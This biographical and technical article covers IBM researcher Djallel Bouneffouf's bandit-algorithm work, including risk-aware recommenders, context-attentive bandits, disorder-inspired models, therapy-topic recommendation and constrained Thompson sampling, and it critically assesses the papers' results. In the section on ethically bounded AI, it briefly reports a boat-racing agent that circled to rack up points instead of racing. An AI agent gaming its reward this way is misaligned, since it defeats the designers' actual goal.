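# Djallel Bouneffouf: bandit algorithms researcher at IBM Research

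## His career and the bandit problem

Djallel Bouneffouf is a machine-learning researcher at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. He works mainly on the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. His doctorate, from a French engineering school, was on recommending content to people on their mobile phones. At IBM, he and his colleagues used bandit methods to teach software agents ethical limits from examples. Since 2024 he has co-written papers on the value alignment of language models, which means making them act in accordance with human values.

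### From Évry to IBM

Bouneffouf received his doctorate in 2013 from Télécom SudParis in Évry, outside Paris, according to *Djallel Bouneffouf 0001*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. By September 2014 he was at Orange Labs in Lannion, a research site of the French telephone company Orange, and *Freshness-Aware Thompson Sampling* (2014) lists it as his affiliation.

He then moved to the Genome Sciences Centre in Vancouver, which dblp lists under the University of British Columbia. There he switched from bandits to clustering, which sorts data points into groups. He and Inanç Birol wrote a method that keeps clustering practical on large datasets by using only a sample of the similarities between points. It was released on 5 June 2015, according to the centre's software page (BCGSC, *Sampling with Minimum Sum of Squared Similarities*, 2015).

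Bouneffouf most likely moved to IBM between June 2015 and May 2017. Neither dblp nor his university biography gives the year, so this estimate relies on the addresses on his papers. *Context Attentive Bandits* by Bouneffouf, Rish and colleagues (2017), which he wrote with two researchers at the Watson center and one at Orange Labs, lists an IBM address for him by May 2017. Such addresses can lag well behind a person's actual post. In January 2016, *Exponentiated Gradient Exploration for Active Learning* (2016) still listed him at Télécom SudParis, more than two years after his doctorate and after his work in Lannion and Vancouver.

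Bouneffouf worked for IBM "in the USA and Ireland" for a decade, according to an undated Fordham University biography, *Djallel, Bouneffouf*, which gives no dates for either country. His papers suggest that he worked in New York first. He gave the Yorktown Heights address again in July 2020, on *Spectral Clustering using Eigenspectrum Shape Based Nyström Sampling* (2020), and a New York address in January 2021, on *Etat de l'art sur l'application des bandits multi-bras* (2021), a French-language survey of bandit applications. He may have worked in Ireland later, or too briefly for it to show in these papers. In July 2025, dblp listed the Watson center as his current affiliation. Neither dblp nor Fordham gives his job title.

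### Publications, citations and patents

On 7 July 2025, dblp listed 8 journal articles, 62 conference and workshop papers, 71 preprints and his thesis. Many of the preprints were later published as conference papers, often under the same title, so the 142 items include duplicates. Ten of the papers appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) between 2015 and 2024, and four at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). ML Anthology, a narrower index, listed 25 of his papers in April 2026, including work at ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine-learning conferences. He wrote many of the early preprints alone, but most of his work since 2017 has been with co-authors.

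Bouneffouf had four granted US patents as of April 2026, according to Patent Leaderboard. The three most recent, from April 2023, August 2024 and June 2025, cover building machine-learning pipelines automatically, learning when the real reward arrives late, and optimizing molecules. TREA, another patent directory, lists IBM as the owner and also lists pending applications.

Fordham's biography credits him with more than 3,000 citations and over 100 publications "in top-tier conferences". The second figure is hard to reconcile with dblp, which lists fewer conference and workshop papers than that in total. The biography also says, citing Google Scholar, that he is the tenth most cited scientist "in his field", but it doesn't name the field. Google Scholar has no official fields. Researchers choose their own labels for their profiles, and the site ranks everyone with the same label by total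 citations. The label behind his ranking must be a narrow one, because 3,000 citations would come nowhere near the top ten under "machine learning". Such a ranking is weak evidence of standing, because it leaves out anyone who has no profile or chose a different wording, and it counts all of a joint paper's citations for every co-author.

Another researcher has the same name, which complicates searches. This researcher, listed in dblp as *Djallel Bouneffouf 0002*, received a doctorate in 2008 from the University of Sciences and Technology Houari Boumediene in Algiers. The thesis was on how reasoning about time helps a computer judge whether one text follows from another. dblp lists it and a related 2013 preprint separately from the IBM researcher's work.

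### The bandit problem

The bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and has to spend money playing them to find the best one. Each option is called an arm. In the standard version, which Bouneffouf and Rish (2019) describe in *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits*, every arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. The learner plays one arm per round and receives a reward from that arm's distribution, regardless of which arms it played before. It aims to maximize its total reward.

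The problem is hard because the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. A doctor who gives a patient one drug learns how the patient fared on it, but not how the same patient would have fared on another. In ordinary supervised learning, a program that mislabels a picture of a dog as a cat is then given the correct label, whereas a bandit learner finds out only that "cat" earned nothing. It therefore has to spend some rounds on exploration, which means trying arms to learn about them. In each of those rounds it may miss the higher reward of exploitation, which means choosing the arm that looks best so far. In a clinical trial, exploration means giving patients the new drug instead of the known one.

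In a contextual bandit, the learner sees information about the situation, called the context, before each choice. For the doctor, the context is the patient's medical record, and for a film recommender it is the user's profile. The best arm for one patient may be a poor one for the next, so the learner needs a policy, a rule for choosing an arm in each situation.

Both versions assume that a choice does not change the situation in which the next one is made. If it does, as when a treatment changes a patient's condition, Bouneffouf and Rish recommend reinforcement learning, a broader framework that also models how actions change the state of the world.

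The usual yardstick for a bandit method is regret, the reward lost by not having made the best choice in every round. Bouneffouf, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Exploitation of Clustering and History Information in Multi-Armed Bandit*, add up the shortfall of every round, meaning the best arm's average reward minus that of the arm played. Grouped by arm, the expected regret after $T$ rounds comes to

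$$\text{expected regret}=\sum_{k}(\theta^{*}-\theta_k)\times\mathbb{E}[n_k(T)]$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the average reward of arm $k$, and $\theta^{*}$ is that of the best arm. The difference between them, called the arm's gap, is the average reward lost by playing arm $k$ once instead of the best arm. The count $n_k(T)$ is the number of times the learner has played arm $k$ by round $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value. A good method rarely plays arms with large gaps.

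In the contextual version, regret compares the learner's choices with the best choice for each situation, so a learner that settles on the arm with the best overall average can still accumulate regret. With or without context, computing regret requires knowing the true averages. Researchers therefore often test their methods on simulated or labeled data, where they know the right answer and hide it from the learner.

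### Three methods and a small example

Suppose a service can recommend one of two films and earns a reward of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Users click on film A 60% of the time and on film B 40% of the time, but the service does not know this. So far it has shown A ten times and received six clicks, and has shown B four times and received two. Showing B four times instead of A reduced its expected number of clicks by $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. The service must now choose which film to show next.

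The simplest method is ε-greedy. In each round the algorithm picks an arm at random with a small fixed probability ε, say 0.1, and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average so far. Film A leads by 0.60 to 0.50, so the service shows A with probability 0.95, which is 0.90 from the greedy rounds plus 0.05 from the random ones.

The method is easy to build, but it never stops exploring. Even when the data have made clear which film is better, it still shows film B in 5% of rounds. Each of those showings loses an expected 0.2 clicks, which adds up to 10 lost clicks in every thousand rounds. Designers can reduce this loss by lowering ε over time. Setting ε to zero at the start is risky because, after a few unlucky early showings, the better film might never be shown again.

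Upper confidence bound methods direct the exploration to the arms about which the learner knows least. After $t$ rounds the standard algorithm gives each arm the score

$$\hat{\theta}_k(t)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_k(t)}}$$

and plays the arm with the highest one. The first term is the arm's average reward so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks each time the algorithm plays the arm and creeps up while the arm sits idle. The score is thus an optimistic estimate: the arm might be this good, given how little the learner has seen of it.

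After 14 rounds, film A scores $0.60+0.73=1.33$ and film B scores $0.50+1.15=1.65$, so the service shows B. If the user does not click, B still scores higher, 1.44 to 1.34, and the service shows it again. After a second miss, B falls to 1.29 against 1.34, and the service returns to A. The regret of this method grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The logarithm of a million is only twice that of a thousand, so mistakes become rare in later rounds.

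Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 paper, explores at random in proportion to the uncertainty. It draws a random guess of each option's value from the current probability distribution for that value, then picks the option with the highest guess. In the version for rewards of 0 or 1 that Bouneffouf describes in the 2014 paper, every option starts with the distribution Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the option's distribution becomes Beta($S+1$, $F+1$), which narrows around the observed success rate as data accumulate.

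Film A now has Beta(7, 5) and film B has Beta(3, 3). B's distribution has a lower mean but is wider, and a draw from it beats a draw from A's about 37% of the time. Two more misses for B would lower that to about 17%.

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 10 | 4 |
| Clicks | 6 | 2 |
| Average so far | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Chance of the next showing, ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Chance of the next showing, upper confidence bound | 0% | 100% |
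| Chance of the next showing, Thompson sampling | 63% | 37% |

Contextual Thompson sampling applies the same idea when the situation changes from round to round. In *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems*, Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) describe the context in round $t$ as a list of $d$ numbers, $c(t)$, and assume that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of them, $\mu_k^{\top}c(t)$. The algorithm's task is to learn the weights $\mu_k$, which are unknown. It works as follows.

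1. For each arm, start with an estimate $\hat{\mu}_k$ of zero for every weight, a running total $f_k$ of zero, and a matrix $B_k$ equal to the identity matrix. $B_k$ will record how much the learner has seen of each kind of context.
2. Observe the context $c(t)$.
3. For each arm, draw a random set of weights $\tilde{\mu}_k$ from a normal distribution with center $\hat{\mu}_k$ and covariance $v^2B_k^{-1}$.
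4. Play the arm with the highest value of $c(t)^{\top}\tilde{\mu}_k$.
5. Observe the reward $r$. For the played arm only, add $c(t)c(t)^{\top}$ to $B_k$ and $c(t)\,r$ to $f_k$, then set $\hat{\mu}_k=B_k^{-1}f_k$.

The film service example shows how context helps. The context is (1, 0) when the user is at the office and (0, 1) at home. In the same 14 rounds, film A had six clicks from eight showings at the office and none from two at home. Film B had none from two showings at the office and two from two at home.

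For film A, the matrix $B_k$ now has 9 and 3 on its diagonal, one more than the number of showings in each place, and the estimated weights are $6/9=0.67$ for the office and 0 for home. Film B has 3 and 3 on the diagonal, with weights of 0 and $2/3=0.67$. With $v$ set to 1 for simplicity, the service shows A to a user at the office about 84% of the time and B to a user at home about 79% of the time, whereas without the context A had looked like the better film.

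The constant $v$ sets how widely the guesses scatter, and so how much the algorithm explores. Balakrishnan and colleagues use the theoretical value of $v$, which grows with the square root of the number of features, so an algorithm that tracks many facts about its users starts out exploring more.

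## Bandit research from mobile recommendation to models of human behavior, 2011–2023

Bouneffouf's doctoral thesis, *DRARS, A Dynamic Risk-Aware Recommender System* (2013), is about software that suggests documents to people on their phones. He worked on the problem with Amel Bouzeghoub and Alda Lopes Gançarski, who were in the same department at Télécom SudParis. What users want to read depends on the time, where they are and who they are with, and new documents keep arriving, so the software has to keep exploring.

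A bad suggestion matters more in some situations than in others. Bouneffouf (2014), in *Context-Based Information Retrieval in Risky Environment*, defines risk as the possibility of disturbing or upsetting the user. He argues that the system should only exploit what it has already learned when the user is in a professional meeting, but can experiment when the user is at home, or on holiday with friends.

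### How R-UCB adjusts exploration to risk

An earlier algorithm by Bouneffouf, Bouzeghoub and Gançarski exploited in critical situations and explored in non-critical ones. Their 2013 paper *Risk-Aware Recommender Systems* replaced it with R-UCB, which gives each situation a risk level between 0 and 1. Bouneffouf describes a fuller version in *R-UCB* (2014).

1. Describe the current situation by three concepts, for place, time and company, such as "office, morning, client". Each concept sits in a tree that runs from general concepts to specific ones.
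2. Find the most similar past situation. For each pair of concepts, the similarity is twice the depth of their closest common ancestor in the tree, divided by the sum of their own depths. The overall similarity is the average over the three pairs.
3. Score every document that the system recommended in that past situation, using its click rate plus the upper confidence bound bonus for uncertainty.
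4. Compute the risk $R$ of the current situation, and from it the probability of exploring, $\varepsilon$.
5. Fill each place in the list of suggestions with the best-scoring document left, or, with probability $\varepsilon$, with a random one.
6. Record the clicks and update the risk levels.

The probability of exploring falls in a straight line as the risk rises:

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\max}-R\,(\varepsilon_{\max}-\varepsilon_{\min})$$

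Bouneffouf set $\varepsilon_{\max}$ to 0.5 and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ to 0.1 after trying different values on half of the critical situations in his data. About one suggestion in ten is therefore random even in the riskiest meeting. He kept this minimum so that the system would continue learning which documents suit critical situations.

The risk $R$ is a weighted average of three measures. The first uses risk levels attached to the concepts. In the 2013 study, a commercial manager served as the expert on risk, and the critical situations included any meeting with a client and any morning at the company. The second measure is a situation's similarity to a typical critical situation plus 0.3, capped at 1. For the third, the system assumes that a situation is riskier when users click less often in it.

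Suppose a salesperson is visiting a client, and the three measures are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. With equal weights, the risk $R$ is 0.8 and $\varepsilon$ is $0.5-0.8\times0.4=0.18$, so about two in ten suggestions are random. If the salesperson were on holiday and the risk were 0.2, about four in ten would be random.

The click measure could make the system explore less when it should explore more. People may ignore suggestions because they are busy, but also because the suggestions are poor, which calls for more exploration.

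The 2013 version had no click measure and used a different formula, $\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\max}-R\,(1-\varepsilon_{\min})$. With the same settings, this formula gives a negative probability for any risk above 0.56. A separate rule fixed $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 once the risk passed a threshold, but this prevented negative values only above that threshold. The 2014 formula always stays between 0.1 and 0.5.

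### Tests on logged data and on users

The data came from professionals using a mobile application made by the company Nomalys. Over two months, the application recorded 356,738 situations and about 5.5 million entries on what users clicked and how long they read. By Bouneffouf's measure, 43% of the situations were risky. The riskiest occurred mostly at the office and next most often at business lunches.

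For the offline test, he drew 100,000 cases from these records. In each of 10,000 rounds, an algorithm received a random case with more than 20 documents and had to recommend ten of them. The score was the average click rate. R-UCB ended with twice the click rate of a baseline that never explored. The best competitor, which explores more when its estimates fluctuate, reached 1.5 times the baseline. Algorithms with fixed exploration rates of 10% and 50% did worse than these two, and R-UCB's lead was larger in riskier situations.

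A simulation of this kind cannot show how users would react to the algorithm's own suggestions. The algorithms could pick only from documents already on record for a case, so the test provides little evidence about documents the user had never come across, which are the main reason to explore. It also did not measure disturbance, so an unclicked suggestion counted the same in a client meeting as on a beach, even though the method assumes that it does more harm in the meeting. Nicol devoted a thesis, *Data-driven evaluation of Contextual Bandit algorithms and applications to Dynamic Recommendation*, to the difficult problem of judging a recommender from old logs.

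Bouneffouf also ran an online test with 3,000 users in three groups. Nobody received recommendations in the first week, and each group had a different algorithm in the second. The average number of new documents that a user opened rose from 17.1 to 29.0 with R-UCB, and from 16.3 to 23.2 with the best competitor from the offline test. This is better evidence than the offline test because real people were responding to the suggestions. But R-UCB had recommended only 6.3 of the 29 documents before the user opened them. He believes that exploration caused most of the remaining increase, but no group went without recommendations in the second week to check this. He did not report results separately for risky situations.

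The document-search study compared three groups among 3,500 users over 28 days. Users averaged 0.82 clicks on the top ten results per search with all three risk measures, 0.74 with the similarity measure alone, and 0.52 with no exploration. No group had a fixed amount of exploration, so much of the gain over 0.52 may have come from exploration itself rather than from adjusting it to risk.

### Choosing which information to read

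At Orange Labs, Bouneffouf and Raphaël Féraud studied bandits whose rewards change over time in a known pattern, as when a listener tires of a song. They also worked on neural networks for contextual bandits. In Vancouver, Bouneffouf and Inanç Birol developed a sampling method for clustering. In 2016 they added a theoretical analysis and a version that combines several samples.

He returned to contextual bandits at IBM, with Féraud and two colleagues at the Watson center, Irina Rish and Guillermo Cecchi. A contextual bandit algorithm normally has access to the whole context, but this isn't always practical. A doctor, for example, can ask a patient only so many questions before prescribing a drug. In *Context Attentive Bandits*, Bouneffouf and colleagues let the algorithm read only a fixed number $d$ of the $N$ features in each round, so it has to learn which features are worth reading as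 well as which arm to play.

Their algorithm, Thompson Sampling with Restricted Context (TSRC), uses Thompson sampling twice in every round.

1. For each feature, keep a count of successes and failures in the rounds when the learner read it. Draw a random guess of the feature's value from the corresponding Beta distribution.
2. Read the $d$ features with the highest guesses, and set all the others to zero.
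3. Use contextual Thompson sampling on this partly empty context to choose an arm.
4. Observe the reward. Update the weights of the chosen arm and the counts of the features that the learner read.

If a doctor can ask two of four questions, and the guessed values of asking about age, smoking, diet and family history are 0.62, 0.58, 0.35 and 0.41, the doctor asks about age and smoking. The value of a pair is the sum of its two guesses, so the algorithm does not need to compare every pair. This makes it fast, but every feature in a successful pair gets the same credit, so it may struggle with features that are informative only in combination.

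The published pseudocode appears to contain a slip. It updates the counts only when the reward is 1, so the failure counts would never grow. In the paper's description of the method, both counts grow, and the authors presumably ran that version.

They tested TSRC on four public datasets from the University of California, Irvine (UCI). They turned each labeled classification dataset into a bandit problem by treating the classes as arms and giving a reward of 1 for the correct class. The learner was limited to reading 5%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the features. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, averaged over these four limits.

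| Dataset | Features | No context | Same random features throughout | New random features each round | TSRC | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype (forest types) | 95 | 70.5 | 72.3 | 82.7 | 53.5 | 35.3 |
| CNAE-9 (company descriptions) | 857 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 80.0 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Internet Advertisements | 1,558 | 19.2 | 21.2 | 23.5 | 15.2 | 14.3 |
| Poker Hand | 11 | 62.3 | 59.8 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 58.6 |
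| Average | | 58.0 | 55.5 | 61.2 | 49.0 | 40.0 |

TSRC had the lowest average error of the methods with limited information, but most of its lead came from Covertype. On CNAE-9 it only tied with a fixed random set of features, and on Poker Hand it did slightly worse than random features that changed every round. About 49% of Covertype's records are lodgepole pine, so a program that always gave that answer would be wrong 51% of the time, less often than TSRC was on average. TSRC did much better on Covertype with 75% of the features, when it was about as accurate as the method that read them all.

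Bouneffouf and his co-authors also tested a changing environment by changing the class labels every 500,000 rounds. They wrote a variant for it that judges features by recent rounds only. This variant had the lowest error on all four datasets, lower even than the method that read every feature (60.6% against 68.5% on Covertype). None of the other methods discarded old data, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from discarding it and how much from choosing features well.

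*Double-Linear Thompson Sampling for Context-Attentive Bandits* (2020), by Bouneffouf, Féraud, Rish and two co-authors, generalized the problem to a learner that always observes some features and chooses which others to observe. The paper appeared at a conference in 2021.

### Imitating disorders of reward processing

Several disorders change how people learn from good and bad outcomes. Parkinson's patients off their medication, for example, learn better from bad outcomes than from good ones. In *Bandit Models of Human Behavior* (2017), Bouneffouf, Rish and Cecchi modified Thompson sampling to imitate such biases. They hoped to describe many disorders with one model and to find better algorithms, since a trait that is harmful in daily life may be useful in some environments.

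Where ordinary Thompson sampling simply adds 1 to an option's success count $S$ or failure count $F$, Bouneffouf and his co-authors put weights on the old count and on the new outcome:

$$S\leftarrow\tau S+\alpha\ \text{ after a reward},\qquad F\leftarrow\phi F+\beta\ \text{ after a miss}$$

When all four weights are 1, this is ordinary Thompson sampling. A $\tau$ or $\phi$ below 1 makes past rewards or misses count for less, and raising $\alpha$ or $\beta$ makes a new reward or miss count for more.

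The film with six clicks from ten showings has $S=7$ and $F=5$. If the next user does not click, ordinary Thompson sampling raises $F$ to 6, and the film's estimated click rate falls from 58% to 54%. The Parkinson's model has $\phi=0.5$ and $\beta=100$, so $F$ jumps to 102.5 and the estimate falls to 6%, which almost rules the film out.

Forgetting also limits how certain the learner can become about its favorite option, however often that option succeeds. With $\tau=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, $S$ levels off at 2 during a long run of rewards, because each round halves the old count before adding 1.

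The authors chose the weights by hand from the medical literature, with small random variations. Their "moderate" model, with mild forgetting, represents a person without a disorder. The last three columns of the table give the average percentage of errors in tests where the learner updated only on rewards, only on misses, and on both.

| Model | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | $\phi$ | $\beta$ | Rewards only | Misses only | Both |
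|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 51.5 | 62.8 | 52.8 |
| ADHD | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 52.4 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 51.5 |
| Chronic pain | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 52.9 | 55.5 | 53.1 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 49.6 |
| Parkinson's disease | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 58.0 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 52.6 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
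| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 55.6 | 61.2 | 57.0 |

The tests involved no patients. The authors used the same four UCI datasets as for TSRC but without the features, so the learner had to guess forest types and poker hands from past rewards alone. They write that the models are only inspired by the disorders and that the weights would have to come from patient data.

They also report that their models always beat ordinary Thompson sampling, but their figures do not support this. When the learner updated only on misses, ordinary Thompson sampling had the lowest error on Covertype, though by a margin too small to matter. Picking the best of seven variants after seeing the results also biases the comparison toward the new family.

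The Poker Hand results look unreliable. Six of the eight models have the same average error, to two decimals, in the rewards-only test as in the misses-only test, which suggests a copying mistake. In the misses-only test, ordinary Thompson sampling has an error of 96.7% on Poker Hand. Without that dataset, it would rise from seventh place to second, behind the moderate model.

The resemblance to the disorders is also weak. The authors write that the Parkinson's and chronic pain models did much better with misses than with rewards, as the medical literature would predict. But on average, the Parkinson's model did equally well with both, and the chronic pain model did worse with misses. Leaving out Poker Hand does not change either result.

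### From models of patients to advice for therapists

Baihan Lin, a researcher at Columbia University, continued this work with Bouneffouf, Cecchi, Jenna Reinen and Rish. Their *Unified Models of Human Behavioral Agents in Bandits, Contextual Bandits and RL* (2020) extended the separate treatment of gains and losses to contextual bandits and reinforcement learning. They called the results preliminary. Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi also trained neural networks to predict people's choices in psychological tasks, in papers that dblp lists for 2020 and 2022.

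The group then turned to psychotherapy. Their work relies on the working alliance, which is the bond between therapist and patient and their agreement on the therapy's goals and tasks. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire, and it predicts how well therapy will go. In *Deep Annotation of Therapeutic Working Alliance in Psychotherapy* (2022), Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf estimated it from transcripts instead. Their program turns each thing a speaker says, and each of the 36 questionnaire items, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then scores the alliance by how closely the speaker's words match the items in meaning. The researchers suggested using human ratings to refine and further validate these scores.

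*Psychotherapy AI Companion with Reinforcement Learning Recommendations and Interpretable Policy Dynamics* (Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf, 2023) describes a program that suggests to the therapist what to talk about next, using the scores as its reward. It chooses among seven topics. One is play, another is ways of dealing with stress, and a third covers anger, fear and sadness. The same three researchers presented a related system, *SupervisorBot* (2022), at IJCAI in 2023.

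The data were transcripts of more than 950 sessions with patients who had anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal thoughts. The researchers combined three learning algorithms with three rewards (task, bond and goal) and trained each combination on every condition separately and on all sessions together, which made 45 policies. They then used the 5% of the data they had held back to check how often each policy picked the topic the therapist had raised.

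The best policy agreed with the therapists 64.2% of the time on all sessions together, and another reached 64.1% on the anxiety sessions. Only seven of the 45 policies did better than the 14% expected from choosing at random among seven topics, and the best policy for depression reached only 5.4%. The paper itself describes the weaker results as "trivial solutions". With so many policies and so few successes, the two high scores may be partly due to chance, or to a policy that had settled on one common topic.

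Agreement with the therapist is also a strange target for a program meant to improve on what therapists do, because the test would count a better topic as an error. Only a trial with therapists and patients could show whether the program's advice helps. Lin and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and write that such models should not replace a clinician's judgment, and that patients should know about the software and consent before anyone collects their data.

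## Teaching agents behavioral constraints, 2018–2019

Bouneffouf also worked on agents that must stay within behavioral limits while pursuing rewards. His main collaborators were Francesca Rossi and Nicholas Mattei. Rossi was a professor of computer science at the University of Padova for 20 years before she became IBM's global leader for AI ethics, according to Wright (2019), in *Great Innovative Idea*. Mattei worked at IBM Research in Yorktown Heights before moving to Tulane University.

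Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe the program behind this work in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*. An AI system needs some freedom in how it reaches a goal, and they want ethical principles to limit that freedom. One of their examples of what can go wrong is a boat-racing agent that went in circles, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points, instead of racing.

Designers can write limits on a system's behavior as rules or let the system learn them from examples. Rossi and Mattei had tried both. Their rule-based program compares a person's preferences with an ethical ranking of the same options and looks for a compromise if the two differ too much. Bouneffouf worked on the example-based approach.

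### Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling

Earlier bandit methods with constraints, including Bouneffouf's context-attentive bandits, relied on limits that the designer stated in advance. Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn the limits from examples and then apply them without supervision. For instance, parents who set up a film account for a child can mark some films as suitable or unsuitable, but they will not be there to judge every later recommendation. The researchers' method, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, has two phases.

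1. In the teaching phase, the agent sees a context and picks an arm, and a teacher marks the choice as allowed (1) or not allowed (0). After $N$ rounds, the agent has learned a set of weights $\mu^e_k$ for each arm, which predict how permissible that arm is in a given context.
2. In the service phase, the agent serves users for $T$ rounds. It sees the rewards but gets no further feedback on the constraints. In each round it draws a random guess of the reward weights, $\tilde{\mu}_k$, and of the permissibility weights, $\tilde{\mu}^e_k$, as in contextual Thompson sampling. It then picks the arm with the highest value of

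$$\sigma_{\text{online}}\,\tilde{\mu}_k^{\top}c(t)+(1-\sigma_{\text{online}})\,\tilde{\mu}_k^{e\top}c(t)$$

The designer chooses $\sigma_{\text{online}}$. At 0 the agent follows only the learned constraints, and at 1 only the rewards.

The agent weighs the constraint against reward, so it can still choose a film that it has learned is almost certainly unsuitable. Suppose film A has an estimated reward of 0.9 and a permissibility of 0.1, and film B has 0.6 and 0.9. At $\sigma_{\text{online}}=0.5$, film B wins by 0.75 to 0.50, but at 0.9, film A wins by 0.82 to 0.63.

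It would work as a prohibition if $\sigma_{\text{online}}$ were below 0.5 and the agent's estimates of permissibility were always exactly 0 or 1, though the estimates rarely are. Under those conditions, a forbidden film would score at most $\sigma_{\text{online}}$, and an allowed film would score at least $1-\sigma_{\text{online}}$.

The paper uses the symbol $r^e_k(t)$ inconsistently, both for whether a choice is allowed and for whether it violates the constraints. The selection rule favors arms with high values, so it only makes sense if a high value means the choice is allowed. But the paper also adds up the same symbol to count violations, which requires the opposite meaning.

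### What the regret bound guarantees

Balakrishnan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the regret, measured against an agent that cares only about rewards. With the constants of the first term collected in $C$, the limit that their proof supports is roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{online}}\,C\,T^{(1+z)/2}\ln T+(1-\sigma_{\text{online}})\,c_{\max}\,T\,\lVert\mu^{*}-\mu^{e}\rVert$$

Here $z$ is a constant between 0 and 1, $c_{\max}$ is the length of the largest context vector, and $\mu^{*}$ is the true reward weights. The first term is the reward lost while learning the rewards, and it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With $z=0.5$, sixteen times as many rounds make it about eight times as large, ignoring the logarithm. The second term is the reward lost by obeying the constraints. It grows in proportion to the number of rounds unless the constraints agree with the reward-maximizing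 policy, in which case it is zero. That case is of little practical interest, because a constraint matters only if it rules out an action that would have earned a reward.

The printed theorem has a sum, $\mu^{*}+\mu^{e}$, where the formula above has a difference. The authors write that this term disappears when the two policies agree, but a sum would not. Their proof starts from the difference and switches to the sum near the end.

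A second theorem compares the agent with one that knows both sets of weights and uses the ideal $\sigma_{\text{online}}$. In this comparison, obeying the constraints no longer counts as a loss, and the limit on the agent's total loss grows more slowly than both $T$ and $N$. But the limit has no term for a badly chosen $\sigma_{\text{online}}$. An agent that knew all the weights but used the wrong value would keep making wrong choices at a steady rate, so the theorem appears to hold only if the designer picks the right one. Neither theorem limits the number of times the agent violates the constraints.

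### Tests on films and on a blood thinner

The four researchers first showed the method at IJCAI in 2018. *Using Contextual Bandits with Behavioral Constraints for Constrained Online Movie Recommendation* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) describes an interactive film recommender that also highlights which features of a film make it rewarding or acceptable.

For the full paper, they took the 100 most active users and the 1,000 most-rated films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and filled in the missing ratings with estimates. They gave each user a random age in line with the US census and listed the genres off limits to each age group, without involving any parents or children in the study.

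The experiment also reversed the parents' problem by treating films as the contexts and users as the arms. The agent received a film and chose which of the 100 users to recommend it to, so it could usually find someone who liked the film and was allowed to see it. A recommender for a single child can't choose a different user, so the test probably understates how much obeying the constraints would reduce the quality of its recommendations.

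The second test used patient records for warfarin, a blood thinner that is hard to dose. The agent could choose a low, medium or high dose, or none, and earned a reward for the correct dose. The researchers randomly added two made-up features to the records and forbade the drug for patients who had both, so obeying the constraint always reduced the agent's reward.

The table gives the results after 100,000 teaching rounds in which the agent picked arms at random. Regret is the average per round.

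| $\sigma_{\text{online}}$ | Films: regret | Films: violations in 50,000 rounds | Warfarin: regret | Warfarin: violations in 20,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints given in advance | 0.229 | 0 | 0.526 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.277 | 0 | 0.755 | 143 |
| 0.25 | 0.222 | 5 | 0.525 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 | 0.392 | 4,151 |
| 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 | 0.367 | 4,997 |
| 1 | 0.181 | 27,654 | 0.367 | 5,114 |

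The method worked well on films. At 0.5, the agent broke the rules in 0.4% of rounds, compared with 55% when it followed rewards alone, and its regret was only slightly higher. Oddly, it had less regret than the agent that knew the rules from the start. The 212 violations are too few to account for that difference, and the paper does not explain it.

The same setting of 0.5 failed on warfarin. If each made-up feature occurs in half of the patients, about 5,000 of the 20,000 should not get the drug, and the agent gave it to most of them. This may be partly because a weighted sum of features cannot express a rule about two features occurring together. The best such sum would give a forbidden dose a permissibility of about 0.25 instead of 0. With a setting of 0.25, the agent did much better, with 170 violations and the same regret as the agent that knew the rule. A value that is safe for one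 task can be unsafe for another, and the designer would need some way to count violations to find out.

The teaching method also affected the number of violations. When the agent used Thompson sampling to pick arms in the teaching phase, it made 489 violations on films at $\sigma_{\text{online}}=0$, compared with none when it picked at random. Thompson sampling tends to settle on choices already found to be allowed, so the agent probably learned little about the rest. On warfarin at $\sigma_{\text{online}}=0.25$, more teaching with Thompson sampling increased violations, from 765 after 10,000 examples to 4,714 after 100,000.

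In places, the paper's text gives better results than its tables. According to the text, the film agent at 0.25 committed no violations, but the table lists an average of 4.6. For warfarin at 0.25, the text reports 1,500 violations after 50,000 examples, compared with nearly 20,000 for the other agents. The tables list 2,705 or 183, depending on the teaching method, and no more than 5,142 for any agent.

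### Policy orchestration in Pac-Man

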